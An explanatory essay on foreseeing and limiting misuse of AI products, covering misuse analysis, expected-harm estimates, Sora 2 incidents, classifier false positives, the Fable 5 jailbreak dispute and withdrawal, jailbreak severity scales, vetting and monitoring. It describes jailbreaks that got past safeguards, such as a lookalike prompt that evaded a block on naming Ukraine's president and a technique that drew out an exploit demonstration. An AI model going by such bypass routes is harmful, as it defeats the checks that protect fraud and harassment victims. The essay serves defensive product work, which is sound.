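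A ban can also reach careless providers, which one company's restraint can't, but only if it is enforced. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Suzanne Vergnolle, who studied X's duties under existing EU law, wonders whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce the ones it had. The Commission has started by asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudifiers out of app stores, search results and social networks. If that makes the tools harder to find, fewer people will switch to them when a careful company leaves the function out, and its restraint will prevent more harm.

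## Can a team foresee how its feature will be misused?

A team can remove a dangerous function only if it knows which function is dangerous, and it can set a pass mark only for a kind of misuse it has thought of. OpenAI defends early release on the ground that nobody can foresee every danger, which is true, but a team needs to foresee only the dangers that would change its decision.

### Misuse analysis, step by step

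The voice cloner has one obvious misuse, so a more ordinary feature shows the method better. Suppose a property website builds a tool that helps landlords turn a few facts and photographs into a polished advertisement for a flat. The tool can also edit the photographs to furnish an empty room or brighten a dark one.

The team starts by listing who might want to misuse the tool. Besides the obvious criminals, the list should include people who know their victim, customers who would cheat a little, and people who only want to amuse their friends. Past incidents help because they involve abusers who think unlike anyone on the team. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 reported incidents into 41 kinds of harm, and the team can ask how its tool might contribute to each kind.

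Next, the team writes an abuse case for each abuser. For example, a man advertises his former partner's new home at half the usual rent, with her phone number, and strangers ring her and come to the door all weekend. An engineer who reads this, and not just the word "harassment" on a list of risks, can see that the website should call the number before it publishes the advertisement.

The team then asks how much the tool would add to what each abuser can already do, which is the marginal risk. It also rates how many victims there would be and how badly each would suffer.

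| Abuser | What they do | What the tool adds | Harm to each victim | Victims a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster | Advertises flats that don't exist and collects deposits | Original pictures and fluent text in minutes | A lost deposit | Dozens or hundreds |
| Landlord | Hides damp in the photographs | Some speed; photo editors already do this | A wasted viewing or an unhealthy home | Thousands |
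| Former partner | Advertises the victim's home without her knowledge | Almost nothing | Fear, possibly violence | A few |

If the team combined the last two columns into a single score, the former partner might drop to the bottom of the list because he has few victims. With separate columns, the team can see that his case is rare but severe. Since the tool adds almost nothing to the harm he can do, the team should fix the website whether or not it releases the tool.

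Finally, outsiders test the result by trying to misuse it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) compares ways to organise this testing. Employees know the system best, but they may think alike, lack expertise in a particular crime, or play down risks if they believe the company wants to release the feature. Outside testers bring wider experience, though a nondisclosure agreement may discourage them from speaking up. An independent body could also oversee the testing. The property website can't afford anything so elaborate, but a fraud investigator and an adviser from a tenants' charity would probably find more than ten more engineers would.

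### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry designed the PPOu framework to assess how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. Its three stages are plausibility, performance and observed use. Before starting them, a team chooses which misuses to examine. Goldstein and Sastry suggest drawing on past incidents, expert opinion, published lists of risks, policymakers' concerns and threat modelling, which is a systematic search for the points at which someone could attack a system.

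**Plausibility** is whether the system can be misused in a particular way at all. People or other AI systems test this by red-teaming, and a single success is enough to establish it. Testers at the property website would need about an afternoon to get the system to produce an advertisement for a flat that doesn't exist.

A failed attempt to misuse the system is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, where a team treats a misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that later improvements could make it succeed.

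**Performance** is how well and how reliably the system does the harmful task, at what cost, and how it compares with the alternatives. Researchers can measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, estimate what an abuser would save, or run experiments. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, so someone could plausibly use AI to fake a wave of public opinion.

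The property website could have its testers write 20 false advertisements by hand and 20 with the tool, mix them with genuine ones, and ask 200 volunteers which flats they would pay a deposit on. Suppose the volunteers trust 30% of the handmade fakes and 32% of the tool's, but each handmade one took 40 minutes to write and each of the tool's took four. The tool then makes fraud faster but hardly more convincing. A cap on advertisements per account would remove most of that advantage, which the team wouldn't have known from the plausibility stage. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the testers aren't fraudsters, but it would be unethical to give the tool to real ones to see what they do.

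**Observed use** is what people actually do with the system. Goldstein and Sastry break this down into what exactly the system is used for, who uses it and how often. The evidence comes from the company's own monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. The website's staff may find that most of the doctored advertisements come from real landlords hiding damp, rather than from the criminal gangs they expected.

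But gangs may be interested even if few cases are known, since victims of fraud often hesitate to report it. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and that abusers who ignore today's system may adopt the next one.

A team can study plausibility and performance before launch, but until then its only evidence of observed use comes from earlier products. The framework therefore partly supports both camps. Testing first can rule out misuses that don't work or that give abusers no advantage. It is a poor guide to what abusers want, partly because of mirroring, the intelligence analysts' term for assuming that an adversary will do what the analyst would do. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption code became public. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption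 to hide evidence of their crimes.

### A formula for expected harm

A team that has done this work can put rough numbers on each abuse case:

*added harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success × share that would not have happened otherwise*

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, which calculates the harm separately for each route an attacker might take, then weights each route by how exposed it is under a given form of release. A team could use this approach to compare a public launch with a restricted one. The short version is still useful if the team knows what each term leaves out.

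The number of attempts depends on how many abusers there are and how often each one tries. The feature can change both by making misuse easy enough to tempt new people. The success rate is an average over skilled and clumsy abusers, and it rises as they learn. The average harm can obscure a very large loss to one person. If 99 tenants lose $500 each and one loses $50,500, the average is $1,000, an amount that none of them lost. The harm to the former partner can't be expressed in dollars.

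The last term is the easiest to get wrong, because a feature can cause new crimes and also worsen those that would have happened anyway. Suppose fraudsters without the feature would post 900 false advertisements and succeed with 3% of them. With it, they post 1,000 and succeed with 4%. At $1,000 per success, losses rise from $27,000 to $40,000. The feature has caused about a third of the losses, even though only a tenth of the advertisements are new.

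The property website doesn't know any of these numbers, so it should give each one a range.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False advertisements a year | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Loss per success | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of losses that would not have happened otherwise | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| **Added harm a year** | **$100** | **$6,000** | **$360,000** |

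The highest answer is 3,600 times the lowest, even though none of the guesses looks absurd. The realistic range is narrower, because the team is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on all four guesses. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and the team is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by that factor. The added harm then has a 90% chance of being between about $700 and $53,000.

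The average harm over all the possibilities is about $14,000, more than twice the middle estimate, because the harm can exceed that estimate by much more than it can fall below it. If a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would remove all of this harm, a team that only multiplied its four best guesses would reject it, even though the average shows it is worth buying.

More than half of the uncertainty in this example comes from the number of attempts. Experts seem to find such numbers hard to estimate too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using similar terms. For one of them, ransomware aimed at smaller businesses, nine security experts estimated how AI would change each term. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some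 of that difference may be an artefact, since probabilities can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no fixed limit.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and a product team should be at least as cautious about its own estimates.

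The formula is more useful for showing which guess to check first. The property website probably has records of the false advertisements it already removes. If those records establish that the number of attempts is 1,000, the 90% range narrows to about $1,400 to $26,000.

### What OpenAI foresaw about Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, and the Sora app, where people could make and share short videos. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, described the misuse OpenAI expected, so readers can compare the forecast with what happened.

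OpenAI named two new dangers in particular, misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent. It began with limited invitations and didn't let users upload videos or realistic images of people. It also blocked videos of public figures and other real people unless they had opted in. To opt in, a user recorded a short video of their own face and chose who else could use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark.

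OpenAI then tested the safeguards on thousands of hostile prompts. The safeguards blocked 95.1% of unsafe results for violence and gore, 99.7% for self-harm, and rates in between for sexual content, political persuasion, and extremism and hate. OpenAI gave no figure for fake news reports or for non-sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, although these were close to the dangers it had put first.

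Some users got around the limits on public figures within hours, and others made videos of dead public figures. These were supposed to be blocked too, according to the system card, which mentioned no exception for the dead. Yet Michigan Public (2025) describes widely shared videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. Less than three weeks after launch, OpenAI blocked depictions of King at his estate's request. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that the company also let representatives of other historical figures ask for the same, but maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people. That defence suggests that OpenAI had considered the dead and chosen not to protect them. If so, it misjudged how cruel the videos would be or how strongly the families would object.

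Something similar happened with copyrighted characters. On launch day, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) announced a block on music that imitated living artists or existing works, so the company knew that users might copy other people's work. Yet it allowed videos of cartoon characters unless the owners opted out. Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits, according to Cartoon Brew. Meanwhile, users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform.

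Within days, Altman promised rightsholders something closer to an opt-in in *Sora update #1*. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". The correction was rough. Eight days after launch, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without an error message, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Altman also admitted that people were making far more videos each than OpenAI had expected, so the company had misjudged a quantity, much as one would expect from the experts' disagreements.

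OpenAI had foreseen misleading videos, but its safeguards did little to stop them. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a test for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked Sora to illustrate 20 false claims then circulating online. It produced videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. The app refused to show Ukraine's president by name, but on October 10 it produced a lookalike when the testers asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". Five days later that wording no longer worked, which is the kind of repair that supporters of early release have in mind.

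Twenty prompts are a small sample, and they show what the app could do rather than what people did with it. But Rubinson and Chomnalez also found three Sora videos that drew millions of views as supposed proof that police had pepper-sprayed protesters, with the watermark still on them. OpenAI had anticipated such hoaxes and labelled the videos, but many viewers appear to have believed them anyway. Red-teamers who only check whether a watermark appears or can be removed would not discover this. They would need a performance test with ordinary viewers.

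OpenAI had also expected violent content. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes an account that posted dozens of such videos starting in mid-October. In November, the campaign group Ekō (2025) reported that researchers using teenage accounts had generated videos of school shootings and self-harm. These cases are evidence of weak safeguards rather than weak foresight. Even a filter that blocks 95.1% of attempts is unlikely to stop someone who keeps trying.

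OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. According to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, the company cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics. The Decoder relays a Wall Street Journal report that the app cost about a million dollars a day and had fallen from about a million users to 500,000. It adds that OpenAI staff worried that low-quality videos would damage the brand, but that competition from Anthropic was the deciding factor, and OpenAI moved the computing power to coding and business products.

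Critics had wanted Sora withdrawn for other reasons. In November 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen demanded its removal and accused OpenAI of rushing it out ahead of competitors (Fortune, 2025). When Sora closed, Sam Gregory of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, complained that things seem to change only for business reasons and never because of real harm. He expects the damage to people's trust in what they see to outlast the app (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). OpenAI and its critics thus give much the same account of why Sora closed. The closure is not evidence that misuse had become unmanageable or that OpenAI had brought it under control. OpenAI had published a new overview of Sora's safeguards the day before the closure.

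### Which kinds of misuse teams miss

One launch can't show how well developers foresee misuse in general. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe in model cards, the information pages that accompany models on Hugging Face, with two other sources. One is a repository of 967 risks drawn from research and other frameworks, and the other is a set of 869 real incidents, mostly known from news reports.

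| | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | not given here | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | not given here | 24% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Developers wrote mostly about biased or faulty output, which they can find on their own by testing the model, and much less about what one person might do to another with output that works as intended.

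The comparison has weaknesses. The figures are shares, so a developer who lists every possible misuse but also writes at length about bias would still score low. Most of the cards' risk sections are copies of one another, and journalists favour striking stories. Still, the gap between 4% and 22% is large. One catalogue entry, for a video model, reads "outputs realistic faces". It describes an ability without identifying an abuser or a victim, so nobody could design a safeguard from it.

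When a list of risks leaves out incidents that have occurred, the reason may be the list's scope rather than a blind spot. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked a well-known expert ranking of security risks in language models against a large collection of incidents, and more than a third of the incidents fell outside the ranking's scope. Many of these involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. A product team can also misjudge a list's scope by assuming that a standard list of security flaws covers fraud and harassment.

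The evidence suggests that a careful team can foresee the broad kinds of misuse, especially those that occurred with earlier products. OpenAI expected impersonation, hoaxes and violent videos, and all three occurred. A team whose feature could cause permanent harm of a familiar kind therefore can't excuse an early release by arguing that misuse is unpredictable.

Teams are worse at predicting how many people will try to misuse a feature, which wording will get past a filter, and how the public will react to a fake. They also tend to imagine malicious users, when some of the trouble comes from ordinary users having fun at somebody else's expense. A small release can teach a team a good deal about how many people will try and which wording will work. Showing examples to people outside the product is often an easier way to learn how they will react. For example, OpenAI could have shown the King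 family a few fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. before the launch.

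## Do filters and identity checks hold?

Access tiers rely on filters to block harmful requests and on vetting to screen out users likely to misuse the feature. The tier for the voice cloner assumed a check that stopped 36 of 40 fraudsters. If real filters and checks do much worse, a limited release would allow almost as much misuse as a full one, and honest customers would still have extra paperwork.

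### How to measure a classifier

To test a classifier, a company collects requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, runs the classifier on them and counts its mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Most classifiers score each request and flag those above a cut-off that the company chooses. A lower cut-off raises both rates, so a high recall means little unless the company also publishes the false-positive rate.

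Neither recall nor the false-positive rate measures how likely a flagged request is to be harmful. That probability, called precision, also depends on how common harmful requests are. If half the requests in the test are harmful, a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%. Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the same classifier screens a million requests.

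| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Because of the base-rate problem, only 99 of the 10,098 flags are true, or about 1 in 100. Better recall would barely help, since even perfect recall would add only one true flag. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false flags to about 100, so about half of all flags would be true. The share of requests that the classifier judges correctly is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

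### What follows from so many false flags

If the company blocks every flagged request, it turns away 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If a wrongful block costs a user $2 of time, stopping one harmful request costs honest users about $200. Blocking is still worthwhile if more than a tenth of the harmful requests would have led to a $2,000 scam. Banning an account after a single flag is much harder to defend, because it would be a mistake about 99 times in 100.

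At two minutes a flag, human review of the 10,098 flags takes 337 hours, or 42 working days. Someone who reviews 240 flags a day will find two or three real cases and may begin to approve the rest out of habit. A company can put a second, slower classifier between the first one and the reviewers. If that classifier passes on 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 1,090 flags and need 36 hours, but ten more harmful requests are missed.

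A 1% false-positive rate will feel much higher to users. If harmless requests were flagged at random, someone who makes 50 a day would have at least one flagged on about 40% of days. Nearly all complaints will come from honest people, because fraudsters seldom write to customer support and the victims of requests the filter missed don't know it exists. A company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

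A filter's flags are more often correct where harmful requests are more common. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, half of the flags would be correct. This is a good reason to apply the strictest filter only to risky subjects or brand-new accounts.

### The tests of Fable 5 before its release

Few companies have published as much about their filters as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that vetted defenders use, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests an outside partner sent it, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The requests were about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences.

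Known techniques are the easiest to defend against. To look for new ones, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to hunt for faults. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

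A thousand hours is about six months' work for one person. By the reasoning that gave 59 attempts for the consent check, finding nothing in 1,000 hours is good evidence that such testers would find a universal jailbreak less than once every 330 hours. That is still consistent with as many as 30 finds if abusers spend 10,000 hours between them. The calculation also treats every hour as equal, but the British institute's progress in a short time suggests that skilled testers can get much further per hour than the average bounty hunter. The institute's partial result probably deserves more weight than the total number of hours.

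In the model's safety report, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The filters were meant to make a jailbreak so slow and costly that the company would notice the attempt before anyone used it widely. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have found a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

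### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for three days when a government order led Anthropic to take it offline. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

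On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The order covered foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including many Anthropic employees. It left Americans free to use both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

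Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a first set of American users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

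Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure isn't comparable to the 99% recall in the example above, because it covers a single known technique, and a new technique might get past the classifier far more often. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How serious the bypass was

The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and use Mythos's abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker product because it exposes stronger abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained about Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never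 have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked nothing special. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It said the behaviour was routine defensive work, and that its filters blocked it only because the company had set them to stop many requests that were probably harmless.

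Two outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he found no risks beyond those in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the research report itself after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

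The test on other models is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little risk. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and the other models have less to unlock. Anthropic also ran the test itself, while its best product was offline. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

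### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after Fable 5 returned. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

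| Measure | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

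Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would also rate at or near the bottom. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates its own incident so low, but the principle behind the scale is marginal risk, and Amazon is helping to write the standard.

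Other scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives each technique a score out of ten. Four points depend on how many companies' models it works on, three on how many subjects it covers and three on how dangerous the output is. Suppose the assessors test ten models from five companies. A technique that works on only the most dangerous of them can score at most 6.65. One that works on all ten and on every subject gets seven points even if its output is harmless. That may be a sensible way to rank techniques across the industry, but a company deciding whether to switch off a product needs to know how much harm a technique could do.

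A scale is useful only if people report what they find. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness and notes that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

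The audiobook company would need to adapt Anthropic's scale, which was built around cybersecurity classifiers. Those classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking, such as a fake plea from a relative. The company could keep the scale's four measures and ask, for example, whether bypassing its consent check lets someone make voice clones that other public tools can't.

### False positives since the launch

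The launch figure for Fable 5 was that its filters stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If each session had 20 requests, flagging one request in 400 would interrupt about 5% of sessions. Specialists fared worse than the average user. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to the weaker model.

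The July classifier made this worse for a while. Luta Security objected that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so a filter that interrupts that work slows down the people it should protect.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company cut biology blocks by 85% in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

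Anthropic made a similar change to its cybersecurity filters in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Some of the improvement came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Once a company allows a kind of request, it no longer counts it as a false positive, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Outside organisations tested the looser filters and found no critical jailbreak.

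The base-rate problem remains even after a 60% cut in false flags. In the example above, the cut would still leave about 4,000 false flags for 99 true ones, or 40 to 1.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a public model with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that do cybersecurity work or biomedical research can apply for a restricted-access version through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

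### What an identity check establishes

According to Anthropic, a legitimate break-in test differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company planned to block requests for such work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

Vetting mostly establishes facts that are only loosely related to what a person intends to do. A passport check can show that an account belongs to a real person, but someone planning a first fraud has a genuine passport and a clean record. The man who advertises his former partner's home could pass the check under his own name. The main benefit of vetting is that the company knows whom to report afterwards, which deters people who have something to lose and live where the police would act.

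Checking an organisation gives better evidence of purpose, since a hospital's security team has an obvious reason to test the hospital's systems. But the hospital's reputation doesn't guarantee that every employee with a login will behave well. Payment is the weakest evidence of the three. It makes opening hundreds of accounts more expensive, but a criminal may pay with a stolen card, and spending a lot doesn't make a customer safer.

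The base-rate problem affects vetting too. In the earlier example, the audiobook company's check shut out a fifth of its honest customers, about 40,000 people, to stop 36 fraudsters. It shut out roughly 1,100 honest customers for each fraudster, so a customer who fails the check is still very unlikely to be a fraudster.

Nationality is much easier to check than intent, but the June order showed that a company may be unable to check even that at short notice. A company that might have to exclude one group must either collect the relevant information in advance or exclude everyone. Collecting it means storing millions of people's documents for an order that may never come, which is hard to justify for most products.

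### Fake, stolen and rented accounts

Organised abusers can get ordinary accounts in bulk. According to Anthropic, those who copy a model's abilities by training a competitor on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. As part of its response, Anthropic removed a function these copiers were exploiting, starting with new accounts, so that the defence no longer depended on recognising who they were. These accounts were open to anyone, and a programme that vets each applicant should do better at keeping abusers out.

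Still, outsiders can get into a vetted programme by stealing a user's login. Unauthorised people reportedly gained access even to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose a programme admits 100 organisations with 50 users each, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. The company should expect five thefts a year, and the chance of having none is less than 1%.

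A rented account is harder to spot than a stolen one, because the documents, the payment and the person who passed the check are all genuine, and the owner won't report a theft. Vetting can still make renting unprofitable. Suppose a verified account costs a fraudster $200 and allows one attempt at a $2,000 scam. If the company closes half of these accounts before the scam succeeds, the fraudster can expect to make $1,000 on average and will keep renting. If it closes 95% of them in time, the average falls to $100, less than the $200 rent.

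## Can misuse be caught before the harm is done?

Some abusers will get past any filter or identity check, so a company also has to notice them while they are using the product. The harm they do before they are stopped depends on how long the company takes to notice them and then to act. Suppose fraudsters use the voice feature to cheat three families a day, and the company needs four days to notice and another eight to stop them. By then they have cheated 36 families. Halving the time to notice would spare six of those families, and halving the time to act would spare twelve.

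### From a logged request to a closed account

Monitoring requires a record of each use of the voice feature. The company could log the account, the time, the uploaded recording, the text, the finished audio and the result of the consent check. It also needs details that can link accounts, such as the payment card and the device. If the company doesn't record which account made a clip, it can't trace the fraudster when a parent sends in the fake call.

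Software then searches the records for signs of misuse. A classifier can flag a script that begs for money, and a simple rule can flag an account that clones ten voices in an hour. The rule still works when someone words a script to look harmless, because it doesn't depend on the wording.

The next step is to group related accounts. Five accounts that each clone two voices look ordinary until the company sees that one card paid for all of them. But accounts can share details without being connected. In a report on covert propaganda from China, OpenAI described an account that had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier operation, and judged the overlap too weak to prove a connection. A company needs stronger evidence than a shared image before it bans ten accounts for what one of them did.

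Human reviewers decide what the flagged material is. They should take the most serious cases first, so that a possible sexual image of a child doesn't wait behind 200 suspected spam messages. They also need the authority to act at the weekend without first having to find a manager.

The company's response should depend on the case. A warning is enough for someone who cloned a friend's voice as a joke. In a doubtful case, the company can stop the account from cloning new voices while it investigates. Clear abuse justifies a ban, and a report to the police if someone has lost money or is in danger. Investigators sometimes delay a ban because it would alert the rest of a network, but the delay is hard to defend while the network is still hurting people.

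Finally, the team uses the case to improve its filters. It can add the fraudster's script to the classifier's training examples and search older records for accounts that used the same method. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence, from detecting misuse to strengthening safeguards. Some of Anthropic's leads come from partner organisations and public sources, which can show what an abuser does outside the product.

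### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Reviewers can read only a tiny share of what people do with a popular product, and most users wouldn't want them to read more. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows analysts how people use Claude without requiring them to read individual conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
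2. Software groups conversations that are about similar things.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out details that could identify anyone.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model checks the summaries for private information that slipped through.

Analyzing many conversations together can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, though each conversation looked harmless on its own. It also found kinds of harmless conversation that its classifiers often flagged, such as players of fantasy games describing a fight.

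Discarding small groups protects privacy but also hides rare abusers. If the audiobook company used a similar tool and discarded every group with fewer than 50 accounts, its 40 fraudsters would not appear in the results, even if the software grouped them perfectly. The company would still need to flag individual accounts to catch them.

Both methods depend on how long the company keeps its records. If it deletes them after a week and a parent takes three weeks to realise that a call was fake, nobody can trace the clip. The company also can't spot an abuser who clones one voice every two weeks, or search last month's requests with a better classifier. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which would be long enough for that parent.

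Storing recordings for longer increases the risk that someone steals them. As a compromise, the company could delete the audio after a short time but keep a compact fingerprint of each clip for a year. It could then still match a reported clip to an account after deleting the audio.

### Measures to set before launch

A team should decide before launch how quickly it expects to catch misuse, for the same reason it sets a pass mark before testing. Four measures cover most of what the team needs.

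| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful use to the first correct flag or report | It leaves out misuse that nobody has found |
| Time to act | From that flag or report until the misuse stops | Closing one account looks like success even if the method still works for others |
| Repeat offences | Share of banned abusers who return within 90 days | It looks best when the company fails to recognise those who return |
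| Reports from victims who are not users | Number received, share confirmed and time to a reply | A low number may mean that victims can't find the form |

If the company catches nine of ten abusers within an hour and the last after 60 days, its median detection time is under an hour, but the last abuser may have done most of the harm. The team should also track its slowest cases and the number of victims in each.

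A company can also meet a target for speed without removing harmful content effectively. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the social network X met targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed such content. Companies should therefore measure time to act up to when the harm stops, not when someone opens the report.

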